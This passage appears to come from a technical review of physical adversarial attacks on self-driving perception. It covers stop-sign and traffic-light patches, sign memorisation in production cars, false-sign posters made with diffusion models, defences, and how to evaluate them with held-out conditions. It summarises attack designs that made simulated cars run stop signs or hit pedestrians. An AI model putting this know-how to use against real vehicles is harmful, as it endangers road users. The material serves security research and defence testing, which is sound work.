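Each combination was run only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The low overall success rate is therefore more reliable than a zero for any single combination. Wang, Xie and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is much too high for a test of four models, because it includes every vehicle sold by all five brands, one of which they didn't test.

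The low speed probably also made hiding the signs harder. A car covers 50 metres in about 22 seconds at 5 mph and in 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the tested cars had about five times as long to detect each sign as they would on an ordinary street.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars stored the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

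If a car memorises the signs it detects, one brief detection can defeat an attack meant to hide a sign. For example, if the car detects the sign for a second at 40 metres, hiding it perfectly from then on achieves nothing. Memorisation helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, because one brief success can be enough.

The researchers say memorisation may be a major reason for the low success rate, but their results support this less clearly than their reasoning does.

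| Function | Keeps the sign in memory | Patches that worked |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop signs | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop signs | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limits | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limits | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limits | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Memorisation can't explain why C1 resisted every patch, because its function was the only one without this memory. The only function that failed had it. The patches may have transferred badly to C1's model, and the same could be true of C3 and C4. The test can't distinguish poor transfer from memorisation because the cars don't expose their detectors' output for each frame.

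### Measuring success for a system that remembers

An attack's average success rate over frames doesn't account for the car's memory of signs it has already detected. Suppose a patch always hides a sign in the near half of the approach and never in the far half. Its average success rate is 50%, but a car that stores signs will detect this one in the far half and display it every time. A false-sign attack with the same pattern also averages 50%, but it always succeeds because the car stores the false sign once it detects it.

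Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore propose two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a sign appear. They divide the approach into $n$ distance bands and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each band, $f_i$ for hiding and $a_i$ for appearing:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^{m/n},\qquad m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

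Here $d$ is the distance over which the detector can normally find the sign, $v$ is the car's speed, and $t$ is the shortest detection time needed to store a sign in memory. The car covers $vt$ metres in that time, so $m$ is the number of separate chances to store the sign in memory. A hiding attack must succeed on every chance, so its rates are multiplied together, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once.

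RP2 hid the sign from YOLOv2, the detector it was made for, in an average of 56.8% of frames across six distance bands from 0 to 30 metres. The rates in the six bands were 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100%. At 30 mph, SysHA is about 15% if the car needs one second to memorise a sign, and about 2% if it needs half a second. The average over three speeds and memorisation times $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second is 6.6%.

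| Hiding attack | Frame average, own detector | SysHA, own detector | Frame average, six other detectors | SysHA, six other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The RP2 and FTE attacks unexpectedly have higher SysHA scores on detectors they weren't tuned to than on the ones they were. This may be because some of the six detectors often miss this sign even without a patch.

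The new measures can also reverse which version of an attack ranks higher. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. By the frame average, the hiding version is about three times as successful against the detector it was made for, but the appearing version scores 87.6% on SysAA and the hiding version 45.1%. On unfamiliar detectors, the appearing version scores 64.2% and the hiding version 12.4%.

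These scores are estimates that nobody has calibrated on a car. The formula treats $f_i$, a share of frames, as the probability that the attack prevents memorisation for a whole stretch of road. That is reasonable if one frame is enough to store a sign. If the car must detect the sign in most frames for a second, a patch that hides it in 80% of frames might prevent memorisation nearly every time, and SysHA would be too low. The experiment showed that one second is enough for three of the cars, but it did not establish the minimum time.

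### Thirty frames

The effect of memory is easiest to see in an idealised case. Suppose a car sees a sign in 30 frames, the frames are independent, and a single detection stores the sign. An attack that hides the sign with 95% probability in each frame hides it in all 30 with probability

$$0.95^{30}\approx 0.21$$

An attack that makes a false sign appear with only 5% probability in each frame succeeds at least once with probability

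$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79$$

The hiding attack is 19 times as likely to succeed on a single frame but less than a third as likely to succeed overall. To hide the sign 90% of the time, it would have to work in about 99.65% of frames.

Successive real frames are nearly alike, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If the 30 frames behave like three independent blocks of ten, the hiding attack succeeds 86% of the time ($0.95^3$) and the appearing attack only 14%. Assuming that frames are independent therefore exaggerates the difference between the two attacks. Success also changes with distance, so a patch with a high average success rate may still fail over one stretch of the approach.

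The rule for accepting a detection matters even more, because requiring more consecutive detections protects against false signs but makes real ones easier to hide. Suppose the system accepts a sign only after four consecutive detections. If each frame has an independent 5% chance of a detection, a run of four occurs in roughly one approach out of 6,000. The system then almost never accepts a false sign, but it almost never accepts a hidden real sign either, so the hiding attack succeeds over 99.9% of the time. Runs of four would be more common if errors clustered.

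### Stop signs, trackers and braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), members of the same research group, had already used a simulated car to test whether perception errors change what the vehicle does. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, they printed five stop signs with published attacks and filmed them from the driving lane, from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often each detector found the signs in each distance band. In the simulator, they then deleted detections at random to match those rates and passed the rest to a Kalman tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and controllers for speed and steering. The car approached at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

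The car never ran a stop sign, although the most effective attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against its detector. The tracker always confirmed the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. One detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

The 71.2% is an even worse guide than this result suggests. It is RP2's score against YOLOv2, which couldn't detect an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Five of the nine distance bands lie beyond that point, and each counted as a complete or almost complete success for the attack. An ordinary stop sign would have scored about 66% by the same calculation, so the patch added only about 5 points. The inflated model score therefore explains part of the gap between model and vehicle results. This problem affects SysHA less, because a band in which the detector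 always misses the sign multiplies the product by 1, leaving it unchanged.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the patches around the vehicle, in an approach they call SysAdv. Earlier attacks had sampled the sign's size in the image evenly during EOT. But a car at constant speed takes as long to go from 40 to 20 metres as from 20 metres to the sign, and the sign only doubles in size over the first stretch. It therefore looks small in most frames, and the probability of seeing it at a width of $s$ pixels follows

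$$p(s)\propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

SysAdv, which still produces a fixed, printed patch, samples sizes in these proportions. It uses only sizes that correspond to distances between the minimum braking distance and the farthest distance at which the detector can find the sign, since a car that first detects the sign within the minimum braking distance can't stop in time.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original patch | Violations, redesigned patch |
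|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The table leaves out speeds at which the car sometimes ran an unaltered sign. The 10% result also required an extra penalty on abrupt colour changes. Neither change to the sampling had much effect alone. The average violation rate was 20% with realistic sizes only, 28% with the limited range only, and about 72% with both.

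Faster cars were easier to fool because they have to start braking farther from the sign, where it looks small and the patch works best. At 35 mph, the car needed about 20 metres to stop, and the redesigned patch hid the sign from YOLOv5 in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres.

The zero results for the original patches also depended on the system's settings. A tracker creates an object after a set number of consecutive detections and deletes it after a set number of consecutive misses. Apollo requires 4 detections to create an object and 6 misses to delete it, while one research tracker requires 4 and 40. An attack that hides a sign in 60% of frames has a 4.7% chance of causing 6 misses in a row from a given frame, but only about one chance in 750 million of causing 40. When the researchers varied the tracker and the braking force for FTE against YOLOv5 at 35 mph, the original patch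 caused violations in 18% of runs on average and the redesigned one in 98%.

This arithmetic, like the simulation, treats frames as independent. Real misses tend to cluster, so long runs of misses should be more common on the road. The simulation may therefore have underestimated how easily a tracker loses the sign.

Pedestrians had less protection than stop signs. The simulated car hit pedestrians wearing an earlier adversarial T-shirt, used without redesign, in an average of 47% of runs. The rate rose from 7% at 25 mph to 80% at 35 mph. SysAdv raised the average to 82%. The comparison has no runs with an ordinary T-shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened without an attack, but the results make it hard to argue that older patches never affect driving.

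*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign results as a reason to test attacks on real hardware in a closed loop. It also cites work in which patches on the road made a car with automated lane centring leave its lane before a driver could react. A lane-centring system steers continuously, so it has less time to recover from an error than a car approaching a stop sign.

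### A traffic light on a research vehicle

In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) tested a printed patch on a real car driving itself. They placed the patch below a traffic light to make red look green. The car, a modified Audi Q5, used a system called ATLAS, which checks detections from two camera streams against earlier frames and a map of known traffic lights.

These checks stopped several kinds of attack. ATLAS discarded false lights that didn't match the map. When a patch made a light vanish, ATLAS reported the light's state as unknown. At junctions with several lights for the same lane, attacking one failed because ATLAS relied on an unaffected light.

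At junctions with a single light, the patch only slightly lowered ATLAS's confidence in bright, clear weather, but under cloud it sometimes made ATLAS read red as green. When this happened, the car continued towards the red light without slowing down. Closer than 7 metres, ATLAS sometimes recovered the correct colour and lost it again, so the car alternated between holding its speed and braking fully. Within 2 metres, ATLAS always recognised the red light, but by then the car could only stop beyond the line, inside the junction.

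The timing of an error matters. ATLAS eventually corrected its output, but the car still entered the junction. The rapid switching between red and green also caused dangerous driving that a steady error would not have caused.

Pavlitska and colleagues give no success rate, so the test shows that such failures can happen but not how often. They also report distance inconsistently, saying the test covered 1 to 7 metres but giving the best results from farther away. The conditions also favoured the attack, because the researchers had full access to the detector and trained the patches on images of three lights at the test site.

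### The attackers' reply

If a car's memory makes signs hard to hide, an attacker can create false ones instead. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffSign, a method for making posters that a car detects as a traffic sign but most people don't see as one. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on this paper as well as the commercial-car and stop-sign studies, so much of the evidence on both sides comes from overlapping teams.

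DiffSign starts with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise and a written description into an image. The description leaves out features people rely on, such as the word "STOP", and adds others, such as a painted ghost. An optimiser pastes the image into street scenes, runs YOLOv5 on them and adjusts the starting noise until the detector reports the chosen sign. A second loss keeps the image close to the description. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the resulting posters contained a real sign.

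The researchers printed posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The false 5 km/h limit worked in at least 96.6% of frames in all three conditions. The stop-sign poster also transferred to six other detectors, with success rates from 64% to 100%.

The researchers then drove two production cars past posters that imitated a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign, clearing the car's memory after each pass. A passenger watching the display saw the false sign in 97% of passes, far above the 6.7% success rate for hiding patches. A gap is expected if the car remembers a sign after detecting it once, because a false sign then needs to be detected only once, while a hiding patch must prevent every detection. The comparison isn't controlled, because the cars,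 the signs and the way of making the pattern all differed. DiffSign may also transfer better than the older methods.

Both commercial studies measured what the driver saw on a display. Ma and colleagues don't report whether either car slowed down for the false limit. If the dashboard fails to show a stop sign, that doesn't mean the car would drive through the junction, since a person is still driving.

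Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in simulation. The car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs but never for posters made with three earlier methods. The older posters fooled the detector only at short range, too late for the car to react. In a physical comparison on YOLOv3, SIB worked from about 15 metres and DiffSign from as far as 30. A single brief error can therefore change what the car does if it comes early enough.

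### Which goals reward adaptation

When the goal is a false sign, these results support the view that a fixed pattern can work across conditions. The pattern needs to work only briefly, at a distance that leaves the car time to respond, and the attacker can choose a poster that does well at that distance. Making the attack stronger may add little. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' tests, an older technique for making false signs work at more distances raised the frame average by 22 points, but SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

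To hide an object, a fixed pattern has to work almost without interruption over the distances that matter. SysAdv is evidence that a carefully prepared pattern can do this against a known detector in simulation. The tests on production cars are evidence that patches made without knowledge of the detector usually don't, although those patches predate SysAdv's changes and were not redesigned for each car.

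Adapting to live input could help most when the attacker is trying to hide a sign. In the 30-frame example, raising the success rate per frame from 95% to 99% raises the chance of hiding the sign throughout from 21% to 74%. An attacker could gain those 4 percentage points by changing the pattern at the distances where a fixed one fails. For the false sign, raising the success rate per frame from 5% to 9% raises the overall chance from 79% to 94%, but a slightly better poster could do that without live input.

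Memory also makes delay a bigger problem for an online attacker. Once the car has stored a sign, a better pattern in the next frame can't remove it, so the attack has to begin before the sign comes into detection range. The attacker also can't see what the car has stored. Both Wang, Xie and colleagues and Ma and colleagues tested only fixed patterns, so they didn't measure how much adapting the pattern would help against these cars.

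In simulations by Sun and colleagues, JackZebra led a car along a false route. This kind of attack requires a long series of errors, and feedback is more clearly useful for it. A crash may require only one bad decision at the wrong moment, as in the collisions that Bouzidi and colleagues simulated without new camera images.

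## What the difference means for defences and how to test them

Memory and tracking stop some attacks, although engineers added them for other reasons. Researchers have also built defences against adversarial patterns, and often test them on a stored collection of attacked images. A defence can pass such a test by recognising the patterns in the collection, so passing is little evidence that it will stop a new pattern. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) partly attributes the shallowness of existing defences to their vulnerability to patches and noise outside their training data.

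### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with the correct labels, to a model's training data. In its full form it solves two problems at once:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage to the model with its current weights $\theta$. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that damage, and the search then starts again. A cheaper version generates $K$ attacked images once and stores them:

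$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f_\theta(x_k+\delta_k),y_k\big)$$

Training on $K$ stored patterns does not involve searching for new ones after the weights change. The model can reach a low loss by learning features of those patterns and still be vulnerable to a different one.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025, not the group behind ShapeShifter) retrained YOLOv8 on stop-sign images altered by one attack and tested it on images altered by others. FGSM takes a single gradient step, Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and RP2 is the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. The mixed training set contained equal shares of all four kinds of image. The table gives mAP, so a higher figure means a better defence.

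| Training images | Tested on random noise | Tested on FGSM | Tested on Auto-PGD | Tested on RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 70.5% | 72.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| Random noise | Not tested | 89.3% | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| FGSM | 94.5% | Not tested | 95.1% | 87.8% |
| Auto-PGD | 98.9% | 85.6% | Not tested | 85.6% |
| RP2 | 55.1% | 40.8% | 88.1% | Not tested |
| Mixed | 90.6% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 82.0% |

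Training on RP2 stickers made the original detector much easier to fool with FGSM. Training on noise helped against other noise, but none of the retrained detectors matched the original on RP2 images, not even the mixed model, whose training set included RP2. The Auto-PGD column is a poor test of any defence, because the attack left the original detector at 95.1%.

Chen and colleagues also retrained the model that estimates the distance to the car ahead in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. When that car was within 20 metres, Auto-PGD had made it seem 34.5 metres farther away on average. Mixed training cut this error to 5.8 metres, but training on random noise alone cut it to 7.4. Noise alone probably helped this much because the attacked frames were tuned to the original weights, so almost any retraining would have weakened their effect. The paper describes no attack rebuilt against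 the retrained models.

On frames with random noise, the mixed model also underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres away by an average of 43 metres, a serious side effect that could cause needless braking.

Training on stored images in effect assumes a fixed set of patterns. An online attack breaks that assumption by generating a new pattern for each frame, and an offline attacker can break it by printing a new one. The full form of adversarial training assumes only a limit on the perturbation, but it protects the model only to the extent that its inner search imitates the real attack.

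### Preprocessing the image

A preprocessing defence alters the image before the model receives it, and is meant to damage the adversarial pattern more than the scene. It can work whether the pattern is fixed or changing, but only if the attack depends on details that the alteration destroys.

Bouzidi and colleagues applied random colour changes, smoothing and noise to the camera images of the four planners they had attacked with per-frame noise. The table gives the collision rates.

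| Planner | No defence | Colour changes | Smoothing | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 44.3% | 36.7% | 27.2% | 34.5% |
| GTRS-DP | 54.1% | 53.5% | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| GTRS-Aug | 44.6% | 41.5% | 42.4% | 42.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 37.3% | 37.6% | 38.8% | 41.2% |

Smoothing prevented more than a third of DiffusionDrive's collisions, though the remaining rate was still far above the 0.9% without an attack. This was the one clear improvement, but it doesn't show up in the attack success rate, which counts any fall in the driving score and stayed at 100% throughout. Smoothing did almost nothing for the GTRS planners. Bouzidi and colleagues report no runs with a defence but no attack, so how smoothing affects ordinary driving is unknown. They also applied the defences to images that the attack had already altered. An attacker who allowed for the smoothing would probably do better.

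Defences face the same time limit as attacks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a diffusion model that reconstructs the image cut the close-range Auto-PGD error from 34.5 to 5.0 metres, but it took one to two seconds per image, compared with about 20 milliseconds for simple filters.

The same tests included CAP-Attack, an online attack that keeps adjusting a patch on the car ahead. Median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, cut Auto-PGD's close-range error by about 9 metres but CAP-Attack's by only 4. Random resizing and padding reduced both errors to about 5 metres, so live adjustment gave CAP-Attack no general advantage over preprocessing. But for cars beyond 60 metres, this defence produced distance estimates more than 20 metres too short.

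### Finding or masking the patch

Another family of defences looks for the patch and removes it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on images of pedestrians, using 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the average precision for people was 30.7%. NutNet, which uses a generative model to find regions unlike ordinary images, raised it to 76.5%. PAD raised it to 76.1% but needed about 30 seconds per image.

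NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but fewer attacks succeeded against NutNet, possibly because a mask that matches the patch exactly can still cover the part of the person that the detector needs. Evaluators should therefore measure whether the detector finds the pedestrian with the defence in place, since locating the patch is only an intermediate step.

Natural-looking patches were harder to stop. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to how much these patches differ from the ones the defences were trained on, rather than to the lower level of sharp detail that many researchers had assumed was the cause. Retraining existing defences on a more varied collection of patches improved average precision by a mean of 15.09%.

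Some defences use a general property of patches instead of a training set. Local gradient smoothing (LGS), for example, blurs areas where colours change abruptly. Sun and colleagues chose it to test JackZebra because it adds only about 10 milliseconds per frame, and a system running at 20 frames a second has 50 milliseconds for each frame. The patches still contained a strong signal after smoothing, with gradients 10.3 times those of the surrounding image.

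Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee within stated limits. A typical method masks the image in many positions, so that at least one version hides the whole patch, and then compares the outputs. The guarantee covers every pattern that fits under the mask, so an attacker can't get around it by changing the pattern live. But the defender has to set limits on the size and number of patches in advance, and camouflage over a whole car would exceed most such limits.

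Bouzidi and colleagues' analysis suggests a similar guarantee for planners that score candidate paths. Let $m$ be the lead of the safe path over a dangerous one, $\Delta Z$ the change that the attack causes in the planner's feature map, and $L_\phi$ the most that any score can change per unit of $\Delta Z$. The safe score can fall by at most $L_\phi\lVert\Delta Z\rVert$ and the dangerous score can rise by the same amount, so their order can't reverse while

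$$m > 2L_\phi\lVert\Delta Z\rVert$$

The inequality proves only that no switch can happen below this limit, but the paper also treats crossing it as enough to cause one. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend training for larger margins, which would make the guarantee more useful, and adding the geometric check that these planners lack, but they tested neither idea.

### Checks across time and sensors

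A driving system can also compare the current camera image with earlier frames, a map or another sensor. ATLAS, the research car's driving system, could use its map to detect a false traffic light, but not to determine the current colour of a real one.

Checks over time work best against errors that appear in only some frames. A fixed pattern that works in nearly every frame produces a consistent error, which may look more credible than a correct detection that flickers. An online attacker who knows how the check works could try to keep the error consistent as the view changes, or change it slowly enough that a tracker accepts it. Ju and colleagues' camouflage produced this kind of gradual drift even though the pattern was fixed.

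Comparing sensor readings helps when an attack affects only one sensor. Printing a pattern on a van doesn't change the van's shape, so lidar should still detect it. Chahe and colleagues evaded such a check by making their false sign overlap a real one. Lidar data are also vulnerable if an attacker can alter them directly. In simulations reported in *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a PGD attack on lidar data reduced a detector's average precision from about 0.58 to 0.23.

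Having several cameras doesn't automatically provide an independent check. When Bouzidi and colleagues altered only the left camera's images, DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 0.9% to 41.2%, because the planner combines the images before choosing a path.

### Attacks designed around a defence

Let $D$ be a defence and $\delta_0$ a pattern from a stored collection. For the same image and the same limits on the pattern,

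$$L\big(f(D(x+\delta_0)),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\delta}\,L\big(f(D(x+\delta)),y\big)$$

The left-hand side is the result of testing with a stored pattern, and the right-hand side is what an attacker could achieve by designing a pattern for the defended system. The test therefore gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, and the bound may be very loose if someone optimised the stored pattern before the defence existed.

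In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 published defences and found ways around all of them. The developers of almost every one had already tested it against attacks meant to account for the defence. Many had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it enough to the new one. Others had used a loss function that poorly reflected whether an attack succeeded, so even a perfect optimiser could have missed a working attack.

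Their own attacks were usually simpler. Where possible, they included the whole defence in the optimisation. If a preprocessing step had no useful gradient, they ran it normally in the forward pass and used a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. If the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, as EOT does over viewing conditions. Both techniques apply to filters and random resizing in driving systems.

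The 13 defences were not designed for driving, although one checked temporal dependency. The attackers also had full knowledge of each model, which someone attacking a production car would normally lack. Still, most of the defences provided no measurable robustness under the stronger tests. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness must be tested with a strong attack built for that particular defence, not that the underlying ideas are worthless. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that attacks tailored to patch defences could substantially bypass them. Defences that used complex or random models, or properties common to all patches, were more robust.

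An attacker can adapt even a fixed pattern to a defence, so an evaluator needs to test the defence against both fixed and live attacks, each redesigned with knowledge of it. A live attacker who can watch the car can also switch patterns if one has no visible effect.

### A test with held-out conditions

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a defended driving system resists patterns on the vehicle ahead. Before the first run, the evaluator should write down the threat:

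- where the pattern can appear and how large it can be
- what the attacker knows about the model and the defence
- whether the attacker can change the pattern during the drive, and how quickly
- what counts as success, such as a collision or braking later than a set distance.

Deciding the last point afterwards would let the evaluator choose whichever measure gave the preferred answer.

The evaluator should next test the attack and the defence under conditions that weren't used to design them. This means holding out whole vehicles, locations, lighting conditions and perception models. Splitting a video at random isn't enough, because frame 101 may go into the design set and the almost identical frame 102 into the test set. For a defence trained on patches, holding out entire methods of making them is also worthwhile, because Chen and colleagues' results varied so much between methods.

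The first runs should use only familiar conditions, to confirm that the attack works at all. The evaluator can then change the carrier vehicle, the location, the light and the victim's model one at a time, returning to the familiar setting after each, to see which change lowers the success rate. The evaluator can test combinations next, because the drops may not simply add up. In an invented example, a pattern might succeed in 90% of familiar drives, 80% with a new van and 75% at dusk, but only 30% with the new van at dusk. Each change weakens the pattern, and the two together usually leave it too weak to fool the model.

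Four factors, each either familiar or new, give 16 combinations, so testing each combination with 20 drives takes 320 drives per attack. A simulator can cover the full set, and a closed course can check the most important combinations with real light, cameras and brakes.

As controls, the evaluator should repeat every set of drives with a blank panel and with a random pattern of the same size and similar colours. Random patches met Bouzidi and colleagues' definition of success in about half of all cases, so an attack's success rate means little without the random-pattern comparison. Drives with the defence on and no pattern present would show whether the defence itself causes unnecessary braking or other problems.

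A test of a live attack also needs a comparison that was missing from the JackZebra tests. The evaluator can record the sequence of patterns from one drive and replay it in another, at the same times but without feedback.

Finally, the evaluator should record what the vehicle did as well as the errors in its models. Useful measures include the smallest gap to another road user, the hardest braking, any lane departure and whether the car finished its route. Route completion matters because a stationary car breaks few rules. In Li and colleagues' pedestrian-crossing scenario, the driving system LMDrive had no recorded infractions but completed only 2% of the route.

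### How much 20 drives can tell

Suppose the attack succeeds in 18 of 20 independent drives. The observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The Wilson interval estimates the plausible range from the observed rate $\hat p$ and the number of drives $n$:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

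With $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, $\hat p=0.9$ and $n=20$, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

Now suppose the evaluator films a single drive and the pattern works in 2,700 of its 3,000 frames. The formula then gives a much narrower interval, 89% to 91%, but that interval describes only this drive and doesn't predict the next one. The formula assumes independent trials, and all 3,000 frames share the same car, street, light and print.

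Frames from several drives have the same problem to a lesser degree. If each drive supplies $k$ frames and the correlation between frames in the same drive is $\rho$, then $N$ frames carry about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty drives of 300 frames produce 6,000 frames. With $\rho=0.5$, they are worth about 40.

The same caution applies to comparisons. If the pattern succeeds in 12 of 20 drives on a held-out car, the observed generalisation gap is 30 percentage points, but a 95% interval built from the two Wilson intervals runs from about 3 to 53 points. The attack probably lost strength, but the test can't show whether the loss was small or very large.

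If a defence prevents every failure in 20 drives, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 0% to 16%, so it might still fail about once in six drives. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% would take roughly 380 drives without a failure.

Whether test runs count as independent depends on the claim. Twenty drives past the same van can measure how reliably the attack works on that van, but they provide only one sample for a claim about vans in general, which needs many different vans. In a simulator, repeating a run with identical settings and the same random seed adds no information.

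### Safety2Drive and the standards

Safety2Drive provides much of what such a test needs. Li and colleagues built 70 test items for the CARLA simulator, drawing on ISO 34504 and the Chinese and European new-car assessment programmes (C-NCAP and Euro NCAP). The items include a car cutting in and a pedestrian stepping into the road. An evaluator can add bad weather, sensor faults, digital noise, patches or camouflage to each item, and test either a perception model or a complete driving system.

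The published experiments, which used eight items with ten variations of each, show why an attack needs to be tested in more than one traffic situation. A patch cut YOLOv5's average precision from 0.84 to 0.38 when the test car passed oncoming traffic but had no effect in a right turn. A camouflage pattern barely changed the score with oncoming traffic but cut it from 0.99 to 0.49 in the right turn.

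However, in Safety2Drive, Li and colleagues measured the attacks only on perception models. They scored four complete driving systems separately and mention no attack in those results. The attack tables compare altered scenes with clean ones, but not with scenes containing random patterns. Safety2Drive lets testers combine attacks with closed-loop driving, but it doesn't require held-out vehicles or models or set a pass mark.

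The main standards also leave these choices to the manufacturer or evaluator. ISO 34504 sorts driving scenarios into categories. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate, and it excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to analyse those threats but doesn't prescribe technical solutions. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for a structured argument and evidence to support safety claims. None of the four prescribes a held-out test of adversarial patterns or a maximum success rate for them.
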